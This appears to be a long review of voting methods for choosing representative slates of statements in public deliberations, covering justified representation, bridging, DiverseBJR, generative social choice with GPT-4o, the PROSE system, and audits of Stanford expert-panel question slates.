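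Another approach is to check whether a slate would satisfy JR however people had cast their missing votes. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) shows that a computer can do this quickly by counting, for each statement outside the slate, the people who might approve it and might approve nothing on the slate. But when votes are sparse, almost any slate will fail. If each person has voted on five of 300 statements, most will not have voted on any of the eight on a slate, so nearly everyone might be unrepresented.

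### The case for popular, bridging and diverse slates

Selecting the most approved statements is simple and maximises the total number of approvals. Each statement on the slate has broad support, and anyone can check the count. But the same people may approve every statement on the slate.

Bridging selects statements that appeal to groups who usually disagree. The simplest version scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 80% of the left, 60% of the centre and 30% of the right approve a statement, it scores 30%. A statement that 45% of each group approve scores higher, although fewer people may approve it overall. Polis and X's Community Notes, which adds context to posts, both use a form of bridging. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how Remesh calculated each group's agreement with statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

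Supporters of bridging argue that focusing on common ground reduces unproductive conflict and encourages cooperation. Bridging also prevents a faction from winning places by mobilising only its own members. Revel and colleagues cite research in which comments approved across groups tended to be less toxic and more informative than those with the most approvals. This is a reason to prefer such comments in a discussion, but it does not show that reading them makes people less hostile.

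A bridging slate can be a very misleading summary of opinion. Revel and colleagues give an example with twelve people in two groups of six and a slate with three places. Each group has a popular comment that nobody in the other group approves, so both comments get a bridging score of zero. One person from each group approves the same three other comments, which score one sixth each and fill the slate. Ten of the twelve people then approve nothing on it, although JR would require both popular comments.

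The result also depends on how the organisers define the groups, which raises the same problems as demographic quotas. Some systems instead derive the groups from the votes, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that this calculation may produce opposing camps that do not exist in the votes.

A third option is to make the slate as diverse as possible. Hafid and colleagues define the distance between two statements as the share of participants who approve one but not the other. For every statement left out, they measure the distance to the nearest statement on the slate. The largest of these distances is the coverage gap, and their diversity rule adds statements one at a time to keep it small. This can include perspectives that popularity and bridging both miss, and it avoids filling the slate with near-copies. However, it gives groups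 no guarantee of representation based on their size.

### What representation costs

Revel and colleagues tested whether a slate can satisfy JR without giving up much of what the organisers otherwise want. They took ten Remesh questions about protests, each with 105 to 310 participants, and ranked the comments by approvals, by bridging between left, centre and right, and by Google's Perspective API. The API is a set of text classifiers, and the researchers averaged its scores for seven qualities such as reasoning, respect and curiosity.

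For each ranking, the top eight comments were compared with a slate from GreedyCC, which first satisfies justified representation (JR) and then adds the highest-ranked comments. The comparison divides the total score of the top eight by that of the GreedyCC slate, so a ratio of 1.05 means the top eight scored 5% more.

| Ranking | Top eight already satisfy JR | Unrepresented, top eight | Unrepresented, GreedyCC | Average price |
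|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 3 of 10 questions | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Bridging | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Perspective API | 10 of 10 | 5% | 2% | 1.18 |

The largest improvement came on a question about how administrators had handled the protests. The eight most approved comments left 31% of participants without a comment they approved of. GreedyCC's slate reduced this to 4%, and the most approved comments received only 2% more approvals than that slate.

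The figures in the table overstate how much requiring JR lowers a slate's score. The top eight comments by Perspective score already satisfied JR on every question, so the requirement itself did not lower that score. The 1.18 arises because GreedyCC replaced high-scoring comments that it could have kept.

In theory, requiring JR can lower the score much more. With eight places, a bridging slate that satisfies JR may have only an eighth of the best possible score, and if the scores come from a classifier that ignores votes, the loss has no limit. The loss stays small when participants fall into a few groups that each agree on at least one comment. With g groups and k places, one comment from each group is enough for JR, which leaves k − g places for the highest-scoring comments. The best possible score is therefore at most k/(k − g) times the best score under JR, or 1.33 times with eight places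 and two groups. This fits the small losses on the protest questions, where JR needed only one or two comments.

The Perspective API's success is surprising, since its classifiers don't use data on who approves what. It favoured long, reasoned comments, which may appeal to many kinds of people. Revel and colleagues also suggest that Remesh's model may simply predict more approval for longer texts.

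### DiverseBJR and a comparison on six questions

Hafid and colleagues compared more rules on six questions from the same protest data, with 105 to 307 participants each. They called two of the questions controversial because five randomly chosen comments left more than 20% of participants unrepresented. On the other four, five random comments left less than 5%. The researchers judged slates by five measures:

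- the share of participants who approve nothing on the slate;
- the median of this share across political groups;
- consensus, which is the highest bridging score of any statement on the slate;
- the coverage gap;
- redundancy, the fraction of the slate that repeats other statements on it.

They also introduced DiverseBJR, a rule that adds a preference for variety to balanced justified representation (BJR), under which each statement represents an equal share of participants. Two statements are neighbours if the distance between them is at most a chosen threshold ε. In each round, the algorithm selects the statement approved by the most unassigned participants, provided they make up at least a quota, breaking ties in favour of the statement with fewer neighbours. It then assigns a quota of those supporters to the statement. When no statement has enough unassigned supporters left, the algorithm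 picks a statement at random, if possible one that isn't a neighbour of any already selected.

In a small example, a slate of two statements must represent three people. Persons 1 and 2 approve statement a, persons 2 and 3 approve b, and only person 3 approves c. An ordinary BJR method could select a and b, which person 2 supports. DiverseBJR selects a and c, which also represent all three people but have no supporter in common.

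On the controversial questions, DiverseBJR usually left the fewest people unrepresented when the slate had two or three statements. The JR and BJR methods also did well. Choosing the most approved statements left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. Bridging did better than popularity but usually worse than the representative methods. Bridging slates had the highest consensus, while representative slates had about as much as popular ones.

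At moderate slate lengths, the diversity rule could leave fewer people unrepresented than JR or BJR, probably because it chooses every statement deliberately, while the JR and BJR methods fill places at random once no remaining statement has a quota of unassigned supporters. The diversity rule also usually had the smallest coverage gap and the least redundancy, but no rule was best on all five measures. An organiser who wants three statements for a briefing therefore has a good reason to use a representative method. With ten or more statements, how the method fills the places that JR leaves open matters a great deal.

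DiverseBJR needs more work. Sometimes no slate satisfies Hafid and colleagues' definition. The definition rejects any slate that would still satisfy BJR after the organisers replaced one statement with an outside statement that has no neighbours among the rest. If a statement has no neighbours on the slate and somebody submits an exact copy of it, the organisers could swap in the copy, so the slate fails even though nothing is wrong with it. The main experiments also used a very loose threshold. At ε = 0.8, two statements with entirely separate supporters, each 20% of participants, count as neighbours because only 40% of people vote differently on them. DiverseBJR still did better than BJR at every threshold the researchers tried.

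The BJR and DiverseBJR methods are greedy approximations, because exact methods would be too slow for large consultations. The results may therefore understate what the best BJR slate could achieve.

Both comparisons also depend on Remesh's predictions, which the researchers converted into approvals with a cut-off of 0.5. If every participant has a 55% chance of agreeing with a comment, this procedure records unanimous approval, although about 45% would be expected to disagree. If the chance is 45%, it records no approvals. The cut-off can therefore make a single comment appear to have enough support to satisfy JR on its own, or hide the support of a minority large enough to fill several quotas.

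Hafid and colleagues checked their results without predicted votes, using data from a British experiment in which people had rated every opinion in their group. The representative methods again left fewer people unrepresented than choosing by popularity did, except on slates of one statement, where the most approved statement always represents the most people. But each group had only five members and five opinions, so this is weak evidence about consultations with thousands of texts. Both teams used recorded data and did not test how participants in a live discussion would respond to the different slates.

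## Can the guarantee cover statements that a language model writes?

The methods compared so far choose from statements that participants submitted, so they can guarantee a group only a statement that somebody has already written. Fish and colleagues removed this limit with generative social choice (*Journal of the ACM*, 2026). Their slates satisfy balanced justified representation (BJR), which divides participants equally among the statements. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write on the topic, but it depends on a language model performing two tasks well.

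### Two kinds of query

Fish and colleagues call these tasks queries:

- A discriminative query takes a participant and a statement and returns the participant's utility for it, even if the statement did not exist when the participant answered the survey.
- A generative query takes a group of people and a rank r. It returns the statement that makes the r-th highest utility in the group as high as possible.

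Suppose that only three statements about a library were possible, and that six residents would rate them as follows:

| Residents | A: open on Sundays | B: keep the library open | C: start a chess club |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

With r = 1, the generative query returns C, because one resident rates it 6. With r = 3, it returns A, whose third-highest rating is 5, compared with 4 for B and 1 for C. With r = 6, it returns B, whose lowest rating is 4. As the rank r increases, the query shifts from statements that fit a few people exactly towards compromises.

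### Building the slate

The process sets r to the quota, n/k, and fills the slate in k rounds:

1. Run a generative query on everyone who has no statement yet, and add the result to the slate.
2. Run a discriminative query for each of these people to predict their utility for the new statement.
3. Assign the n/k people with the highest utilities to the statement and remove them. If n/k is not a whole number, some rounds remove one person more than others.

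For a slate of two statements about the library, the quota is three. The first round selects A and removes residents 1, 2 and 3. The second round considers only the other three residents and selects B, which they all give a rating of 4. Resident 4 would prefer the chess club, but one resident is too few to meet the quota.

This is the method used earlier to show that a BJR slate always exists, and the same proof covers every possible statement. If a quota-sized group names a statement, the generative query could have returned it while the whole group was still available. The statement that the query did return was at least as good by the query's measure.

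The guarantee applies even if nobody has written the group's statement down. The query finds the best of all possible statements, so a group cannot gain a valid complaint by thinking of a new statement later. In theory, the process also needs few queries, with five generative and 300 discriminative ones for 100 participants and a slate of five.

### When the prompt cannot hold everyone

The first generative query covers all n participants, so its prompt has to contain enough text from each of them for the model to predict what they would think of any statement. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens, or short pieces of text. 5,000 participants at 500 tokens each would need 2.5 million tokens. Newer models accept longer prompts but may not use all the information in them effectively. Fish and colleagues therefore studied what a process can guarantee if each generative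 query covers only some participants.

If each query can cover only slightly fewer people than a quota, no process can guarantee even justified representation (JR). Suppose there are 5,000 participants and a slate of ten statements, so a quota is 500 people, and each query can cover at most 450. Everyone approves one popular statement, but every group of up to 450 people also has a narrow statement that only its members approve. That narrow statement is a perfect answer to any query about the group, so the slate may contain only narrow statements. Ten of them satisfy at most 4,500 people. The remaining people, at least 500, fill a quota and approve nothing on the slate, although they all approve the popular statement.

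Queries that cover exactly one quota are enough in principle. The process could run one for every possible group of 500 and keep the best result, but there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ such groups. Fish and colleagues proved that no clever choice of groups avoids this problem. Even if each query covers an eighth of all participants, no process can guarantee JR with fewer than

(2/k) × e^(n/(12k))

generative queries. For 5,000 participants and ten statements, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ queries with 625 people in each.

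The proof uses an example in which the popular statements are almost impossible to find. It assigns every participant at random to one of five camps of about 1,000 people, and each camp has a statement that all its members approve. Every group of 250 people also has narrow statements that only they approve. A query about 625 people includes about 125 from each camp. It returns a camp's statement only if more than 250 of the 625 belong to that camp, because otherwise some narrow statement has at least as many supporters among them. The process has no information about the camps, so it almost never picks such a group. A slate of ten narrow statements satisfies at most 2,500 people. That leaves at least 2,500 people across the five camps, so at least one camp has 500 or more members who approve none of the ten.

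### Why a sample can be enough

These examples require a separate statement for every possible group, however little its members have in common. Real opinions probably have more structure. Fish and colleagues measure this structure with the VC dimension, a concept from the theory of machine learning. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of participants that statements can divide in every possible way. This means that for each subset of the set, some statement gives everyone in the subset, and no one else in the set, a utility above some threshold.

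If opinions lie on a line and people prefer statements close to their own position, the VC dimension is 2. A statement can appeal to either, both or neither of two people, but among three people it can't appeal to the outer two without also appealing to the one in the middle. If opinions vary in three dimensions, such as social, economic and religious views, the VC dimension is 4.

When the VC dimension is finite, a large enough random sample shows approximately how much support every possible statement has in the whole population. In each round, the process can draw a sample, run the generative query on the sampled people who are still unassigned, and use discriminative queries to predict everyone's utility for the resulting statement. To allow for sampling error, it assigns slightly fewer people than a quota in each round. At most half a quota of people is left unassigned at the end, which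 is too few to have a complaint. The resulting slate satisfies BJR with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of failure the organisers choose.

The necessary sample grows with the fourth power of the slate's length, regardless of the number of participants. Its size is 16Ck⁴(d + log(k/δ)), where k is the length of the slate, d is the VC dimension, δ is the risk of failure, and C is a constant that Fish and colleagues do not calculate. Even if C were 1, a slate of ten with a VC dimension of 4 and a 1% risk of failure would need a sample of more than a million people. The theorem therefore matters for a very large national process but does not shorten the prompts in a consultation with 5,000 participants. Much smaller samples may work well in practice, but the guarantee would not cover them.

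### How well GPT-4o performed the queries

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is several generations old, so these results probably understate what current models can do. In the abortion survey, each of the first 100 participants answered four open questions, summarised their position in three sentences, rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally") and explained their ratings.

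For a discriminative query, GPT-4o received all of a participant's answers and predicted their rating of a new statement. The prediction was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. To test these predictions, the researchers hid one of a participant's five ratings at a time, for a total of 500 cases. The average error was 0.93 points.

The order of the ratings matters more than their exact size, because the gaps between rating levels don't affect which slate the process selects. Among pairs of cases with different true ratings, GPT-4o put 86.7% in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. When both cases involved the same statement, it was right 83.3% of the time, so it was not merely recognising popular statements.

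Generative queries were harder because GPT-4o could write a good statement for a given group but struggled to find people who were likely to agree. The researchers therefore separated these steps. GPT-4o first summarised each participant's views in bullet points and rated how well each person's views matched 50 of these points. K-means and a nearest-neighbour search then formed groups, using the 50 ratings as coordinates. GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group, and the discriminative query determined which one to use. A bad cluster does less harm here than in ordinary clustering because it only produces a weak candidate statement, which a better one can replace.

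To compare the generated statements with people's own, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of four participants and scored each statement by the least satisfied member's rating. A generated statement beat all four members' own statements in 61.1% of groups, and the best of four generated statements did so in 79.0%. A single statement of the same quality as the participants' would have come first in 20%. However, GPT-4o predicted the ratings, because the participants never saw the generated statements. Nobody knows how close the generated statements came to the best possible ones.

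### The slate on abortion

Three statements in the final slate supported broadly legal abortion, and one supported making it illegal in most cases. The fifth opposed abortion as a form of birth control but accepted it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life, and called for better education. After the second sample of 100 people had rated all five, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of the 100 people, 54 said their assigned statement captured their views "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", which gives the 84 reported earlier. The average rating was 5.31, and only one person chose a rating below "well".

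Fish and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which did almost as well. They gave GPT-4o all 100 participants' answers in a single prompt and asked for five statements. The ratings for these averaged 5.15, and 78 people rated theirs "excellently" or better. To look for violations of BJR, they tested each slate against the five statements on the other. The largest group with a common complaint had five people for the full process's slate and nine for the simpler method's, both below the quota of 20. Ten statements are too few to establish that either slate satisfies BJR over all possible statements. Abortion is also such a familiar topic that a model may be able to predict the main positions with little input, so a local dispute would be a harder test.

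The three statements in favour of legal abortion are nearly interchangeable, since all describe abortion as a woman's own decision and a matter of healthcare. About 60 of the first 100 participants preferred an example statement of this kind, so three of the five places is a proportional share, but a reader learns little from the second and third statements. About eight people chose as their favourite an example that would allow abortion only in the first trimester. They were too few to claim a place, and no statement on the slate proposes such a limit.

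### A budget of words instead of statements

A limit on the number of statements does not limit their length. Boehmer and colleagues instead limit the whole slate to B words, and each group's share of the words equals its share of the n participants. A statement of c words therefore needs at least c × n/B supporters. With 80 participants and 160 words, each person's share is two words, so five people can claim a ten-word statement and twenty can claim a forty-word one. The organisers do not have to choose the number of statements in advance.

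The process starts at the highest level of utility and tries different statement lengths. For each length, it uses a generative query to look for the statement that the largest number of remaining people would rate at that level or higher. If these supporters together have enough words for the statement, the process adds it to the slate and removes just enough supporters to cover its length. When no length works, the process moves to the next lower level.

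Boehmer and colleagues also proved what remains of the guarantee when the queries make errors. They describe the errors with four numbers:

- β is the most by which a predicted utility can be wrong.
- γ is the number of supporters a generated statement has, as a fraction of the best possible number.
- δ is how far below the requested level these supporters' utilities may be.
- μ accounts for GPT-4o's tendency to write less than the limit allows. A generated statement only has to compete with statements up to μ times the permitted length.

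With these errors, a group can still have a valid complaint under exact BJR. But the process guarantees that if such a group is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size, at least one member's assigned statement is no more than 2β + δ below the level that the missing statement reaches. The prediction error β counts twice because the model may underrate the missing statement and overrate the assigned one. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no process can improve on 2β + δ.

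For example, if utilities run from 1 to 6, β and δ are 1, and γ and μ are 0.8, the group must be about 1.56 times as large and the gap must exceed 3. In the consultation with 80 people, a group that wants a ten-word statement then needs eight members instead of five for the guarantee to protect it. If all eight would rate that statement 6, at least one of them is sure to be assigned a statement they rate 3 or higher.

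β is the largest error for any person and statement, so the average error of 0.93 in the abortion survey does not give its value. If a single prediction can be off by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 6, then 2β is 6 and the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations with 60 artificial participants, exact BJR held in all 100 runs when there were no errors. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, 45 of the 100 slates violated it. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, all 100 slates violated it, although the violations were much smaller than the theorem allows.

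### PROSE and the clustering baseline

The Proportional Slate Engine (PROSE) implements this process with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. It needs only a text from each participant and a word budget, not the ratings that Fish and colleagues collected. Because GPT-4o tended to overrate short, generic statements, PROSE deducts up to one point from the predicted agreement if a statement omits details of the person's opinion.

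Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE on four datasets. Three consist of 80 patient reviews each, two about a birth control pill and one about a weight-loss drug. They selected the reviews so that favourable ones would not dominate. The fourth has comments by 41 participants in a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The budget was 160 words for the reviews and 164 for Bowling Green.

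One of the four baselines is a clustering pipeline like those that organisers often use:

1. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each participant's text into an embedding.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the embeddings to five dimensions.
3. Affinity propagation sorts the texts into clusters, each with one text as its representative. For every pair of texts, the algorithm keeps updating a score for how well one would represent the other compared with the alternatives, until the representatives stop changing. The number of clusters follows from the data.
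4. Each cluster gets words in proportion to its size. With 80 people and 160 words, a cluster of ten gets 20 words, and GPT-4o writes a statement of at most that length from the ten texts.

Two other baselines each used a single prompt to ask GPT-4o for a proportional slate, one with the participants' texts and one with only the topic. The last baseline was a version of PROSE with five statements of any length. The following table gives the average predicted utility, on a scale from 1 to 6, and the percentage of 100 test statements for which a large enough group had a valid complaint. A lower percentage is better.

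| Method | Birth control, even mix of ratings | Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | Weight loss | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 (19%) | 3.87 (14%) | 3.39 (10%) | 3.54 (5%) |
| Clustering | 3.14 (30%) | 3.28 (23%) | 3.02 (17%) | 2.79 (37%) |
| PROSE, five statements | 3.05 (31%) | 3.11 (34%) | 3.20 (20%) | 2.76 (22%) |
| One prompt with texts | 2.76 (65%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.06 (13%) |
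| One prompt without texts | 2.58 (68%) | 2.77 (41%) | 3.15 (19%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE's average utility was between 9% and 27% higher than clustering's. The gap was largest for Bowling Green, where clustering produced eight statements for 41 people and PROSE produced 19. PROSE's slate covers animal welfare, bullying and arts funding, which are all missing from the clustering slate.

The experiment does not isolate the cause, but the two methods form groups differently. Clustering fixes the groups before checking whether their members agree, and GPT-4o then has to write one statement for everyone in each cluster. Giving a cluster the right number of words does not help if its members want different things. PROSE tries several groups for each statement and adds the statement only if enough people seem likely to support it. This search alone does not explain the results, because the five-statement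 version of PROSE also used it and still scored below clustering on three of the four datasets, since five statements were too few for the range of opinions.

PROSE also used far more computation, up to 25 million input tokens and about an hour for a single dataset. Boehmer and colleagues did not test a proportional clustering algorithm such as Greedy Capture, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap fairer clustering would close.

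PROSE's slates are repetitive. Six of the 19 statements for Bowling Green are about traffic, and several say almost the same thing. Boehmer and colleagues attribute this to the order of the steps. At a high level of utility, a long statement that would suit a whole group often falls just short of the support it needs. A short statement that suits part of the group then succeeds, and the process removes the people it represents. The long statement would have had enough supporters at the next level, but some of them have already been removed. PROSE also accepts very short statements at the end of a run, such as "Disappointed hope" in one slate about the weight-loss drug.

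### Cheaper alternatives to the generative query

A generative query takes many calls to a model, which Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) consider too slow for a chatbot that has to represent a range of views while a user waits. Their paper, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, instead proposes simulating a sample of perhaps 1,000 individuals and having about ten of them answer each question. A faster version of the Spatial Expanding Approval Rule (SEAR), in which people use up weight to select centers, chooses these ten based on predictions of what everyone would say. In tests on political questions and personal advice, its selections were proportional more often than those of k-means. The tests compared the answers only with those of the other simulations, though, and the guarantee for real people weakens as the simulations become less faithful.

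Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, use random samples of a model's output instead of searching for the best possible statement. They look for a single statement that no group may veto. Roughly speaking, a group of 30% of participants may veto a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the model's output to it. The number of samples needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance for error, and no method can always succeed with substantially fewer. Sampling is much easier than searching for the best statement, but the guarantee now depends on which statements the model tends to write. If it rarely writes the statements that a minority would prefer, the minority loses most of its power to veto other statements.

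### What if the predictions are wrong?

The main objection to generative social choice is that its guarantee applies to predicted utilities, while participants care about their real ones. Boehmer and colleagues also warn that a model may be biased towards some viewpoints, and that a participant could hide instructions to the model in a comment.

Boehmer and colleagues' experiments show the difficulty, because no reviewer or resident rated any of the slates. GPT-4o produced the utilities in the table, though with a different prompt from the one PROSE uses. To test both prompts, the researchers compared predictions for 51 Polis participants on five statements that each had voted for and five that each had voted against. Under either prompt, 84% of participants had a higher average prediction for the statements they had voted for. But the size of this difference had a correlation of only 0.13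 between the two prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the evaluation is independent of PROSE. It also suggests that at least one prompt is an unreliable measure of how strongly people feel.

More recent evidence also casts doubt on how well language models predict people's preferences. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models' choices among Chilean policy proposals with those of real people. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.61, where random choice gives 0.5, and a simple predictor based on each proposal's popularity did better. Fish and colleagues got much better predictions, but they had several paragraphs and four ratings from each participant, which is more than most public consultations collect.

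Fish and colleagues reply that their proofs do not depend on any particular model, so the process will improve as predictions do. For high-stakes decisions, they propose that participants vote on the finished slate and on each other's original statements. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement gave a quota of people a valid complaint under BJR. Otherwise, the organisers could rerun the process or choose a slate from the statements that people had voted on.

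This check replaces predictions with real votes, so a model's errors cannot hide a complaint about a statement that some participant wrote. It does not cover statements that no participant wrote, which were the reason for using a model. It also requires far more votes than most consultations collect. Each participant could perhaps rate every statement if there were a hundred participants and a hundred short statements, but not if there were 5,000 of each.

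## How can one check whether a finished list is representative?

Organisers can audit a slate without knowing how it was chosen, as long as they know or can estimate how much each participant values the statements on it and the possible alternatives. Asking every participant to rate every statement takes too many votes in most consultations, so *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) estimates these values from the participants' own texts.

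These texts are questions rather than opinions. In a deliberative poll, randomly selected people discuss an issue in small groups and then put questions to a panel of experts. The experts have time for only a few questions, so a moderator picks a slate from dozens or hundreds of proposals.

### Justified representation with graded utilities

A participant's utility for a question is its cosine similarity to the question that the participant proposed. Write uᵢ(q) for participant i's utility for a question q, and vᵢ(W) for i's utility for the closest question on the slate W. The slate satisfies justified representation (JR) if no group S of at least n/k participants can name a question q, proposed by any participant, for which

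lowest uᵢ(q) in S > highest vᵢ(W) in S.

A group therefore has a complaint if, for some similarity threshold, the missing question is above it for every member and nothing on the slate is above it for any of them. Balanced justified representation (BJR) also uses a common threshold, but it assigns participants to statements in equal shares. Here the closest question on the slate represents a participant, no matter how many others it also represents.

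De and colleagues also considered adding up each participant's utilities across the slate, but found that almost any slate would then pass. If a participant's similarity to each of eight questions were only 0.2, their total utility would be 1.6, while their utility for any one question left off the slate can be at most 1.

In *Proportionality in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how representative a slate is for elections with ranked ballots. It divides the size of the largest group with a complaint by the quota, n/k. The result is the slate's JR value, and the slate satisfies JR if this value is below 1. For example, if eight questions are chosen from 57, the quota is 7.125, and a largest group of six gives a JR value of 0.842.

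Lower JR values are better, because they mean that only small groups have a complaint. A slate that protects every group of four also protects every group of ten, so only the smallest protected size is informative. De and colleagues use the lowest value in their formula and results, but they once mistakenly define the JR value as the "highest" at which the guarantee holds, and they also mistakenly describe their best model-written slate as the one with the highest value.

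### A worked audit

Suppose six participants propose questions about a bus service and the experts will answer two, so the quota is three. The slate consists of the questions from participants 1 and 2 and leaves out participant 5's question about night buses.

| Participant | Utility for the slate | Utility for the night bus question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
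| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

There are infinitely many possible thresholds, but only the numbers in the middle column matter. If a group has a complaint, its highest utility for the slate will serve as the threshold, and that is always one of these numbers. For each threshold, the program counts the people whose utility for the slate is no higher than the threshold and whose utility for the missing question is above it:

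| Threshold | Participants with a complaint | Group size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | none | 0 |
| 0.70 | 3 and 5 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 4, 5 and 6 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 5 and 6 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 1 |

The largest group has three members, so the JR value is at least 3/3 = 1 and the slate fails. A full audit repeats the count for every proposed question and keeps the largest group. With m questions and n participants, this takes about m × n² steps.

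A faster algorithm lowers the threshold gradually instead of starting again each time. It goes through the participants in order of their utility for the missing question, here 5, 3, 4, 6, 2 and 1. Participants 5 and 3 join the group at a threshold of 0.70. Participant 4 would get only 0.65, so the threshold drops to 0.50. Participant 3, who already gets more than 0.50 from the slate, leaves permanently, and 4 and 6 join. Each person joins and leaves at most once, so most of the work is sorting, and the algorithm takes about m × n log n steps in total. For 5,000 participants with one text each, that is roughly 300 million steps instead of 125 billion.

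### Twelve expert panels

De and colleagues audited 12 past panels from three deliberations run by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Eight panels were part of America in One Room, a 2023 deliberation in which a representative sample of Americans discussed electoral reform. The other four were part of two forums organised with Meta, one on AI chatbots in 2023 with participants from four countries, and one on AI agents in 2024 with participants from five.

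The researchers compared the moderators' slates with three alternatives. One was a random choice of questions. Another was the selection of participants' questions with the lowest possible JR value. For the third, GPT-4o received all the questions in shuffled order and wrote a slate of new ones, 100 times per panel. The table gives the JR values:

| Panel | Questions | Places | Moderator | Random, average | Best selection | GPT-4o, average | GPT-4o, best of 100 |
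|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America 1 | 57 | 8 | 0.842 | 1.227 | 0.421 | 0.778 | 0.421 |
| America 2 | 57 | 7 | 0.798 | 1.258 | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.368 |
| America 3 | 54 | 8 | 1.037 | 1.459 | 0.296 | 0.913 | 0.444 |
| America 4 | 56 | 7 | 0.875 | 1.241 | 0.375 | 0.701 | 0.375 |
| America 5 | 48 | 7 | 1.021 | 1.084 | 0.438 | 1.018 | 0.583 |
| America 6 | 50 | 7 | 1.680 | 1.281 | 0.420 | 0.545 | 0.280 |
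| America 7 | 65 | 8 | 0.738 | 1.247 | 0.492 | 0.751 | 0.369 |
| America 8 | 61 | 8 | 1.049 | 1.246 | 0.525 | 0.744 | 0.393 |
| Chatbots 1 | 293 | 11 | 2.234 | 1.267 | 0.263 | 1.052 | 0.563 |
| Chatbots 2 | 272 | 9 | 0.827 | 1.197 | 0.265 | 1.050 | 0.562 |
| Agents 1 | 164 | 8 | 1.268 | 1.203 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.537 |
| Agents 2 | 175 | 10 | 0.800 | 1.267 | 0.286 | 0.785 | 0.400 |

The moderators' slates failed JR on six of the 12 panels. In three of these failures, on America 3, 5 and 8, the largest group with a complaint had seven or eight questions, just enough to fill a quota. The worst slate was on the first chatbot panel. Its value of 2.234 means that about 60 of the 293 questions formed a group with a complaint, when 27 would have filled a quota. The value is an average because the moderator had combined some very similar questions and the researchers tried each of them in turn.

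The best selections of participants' questions had values between 0.244 and 0.525. Finding them is NP-hard, so De and colleagues used an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It counts the people who would have a complaint for each missing question and threshold, and chooses the questions that make the largest count as small as possible. This can be too slow for a live event with hundreds of questions.

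GPT-4o's slates averaged above 1 on three panels, but the best of 100 passed on every panel. On the America panels, this best slate beat the best selection three times, matched it three times and lost twice. It lost on all four Meta panels, which had many more questions. For the best of 100, the figures support De and colleagues' conclusion that model-written slates consistently outperform the moderators'. But the average GPT-4o slate did slightly worse than the moderator's on America 7 and clearly worse on the second chatbot panel. Newer models might do better, and an organiser can have a model write many slates, audit them all and keep the best.

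The comparison is also unfair to the moderators. The researchers chose the best selection and the best GPT-4o slate for their low JR values. The moderators never saw this measure and may have wanted questions that the experts could answer well. One question in the best selection for America 1 asks only how to change the system "to benefit all Americans". The best GPT-4o slate for that panel has the same JR value as the best selection, although two of its eight questions are about the cost of ranked-choice voting.

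These audits also count questions rather than people. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 1,602 participants for the chatbot forum, but its two panels received 293 and 272 questions. The small groups had decided which questions to propose. If no group proposed a question about a concern, the audit could not detect its absence from the slate.

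The audit is now part of the Stanford platform used for these deliberations. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. Moderators can have a language model write a slate within minutes of the group discussions and see its JR value. A heat map shows which participants' questions each new question resembles, so moderators can tell participants how their questions contributed.

### What a pass does not show

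A slate can satisfy JR even if a quota of people would all prefer a missing question. Suppose participant 4 in the bus example had a utility of only 0.45 for the night bus question. The largest group with a complaint about its absence would then have two members. If no other missing question gave a larger group a complaint, the JR value would be 0.67 and the slate would pass. But participants 3, 5 and 6, a full quota, would all still be better off with the night bus question. They have no complaint under JR because no single threshold fits all three. Their objection would be valid under the exact core, so JR is the weaker requirement.

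Passing the test still limits how much such a group can gain. Kellerhals and Peters proved that any slate satisfying JR at every distance threshold has a core factor of at most 2.414. Cosine similarity ranks texts in the same order as Euclidean distance, so a JR value below 1 guarantees this bound for the distances between embeddings.

The JR value measures the size of a group but not how much its members would gain. A group of 60 gives the same value whether a missing question would raise their similarity from 0.50 to 0.51 or to 0.90. To measure the gain, an organiser can also calculate the core factor. For each missing question, a program divides every participant's distance to the slate by their distance to that question and sorts the results. If the quota is three, the third-highest ratio is the factor by which some group of three could get closer. The core factor is the largest of these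 ratios across all missing questions, or 1 if none is higher. For the night bus question it is 1.22, so the complaint is real but mild.

The audit considers an objection only if it favours a question that a participant proposed. If 30 people asked about different details of the same problem, a general question about that problem might suit them all, but the audit would not count its absence against the list unless a participant had proposed it. De and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A list can therefore pass the audit more easily than it can satisfy the guarantee of Fish and colleagues, which covers every statement that anyone could write.

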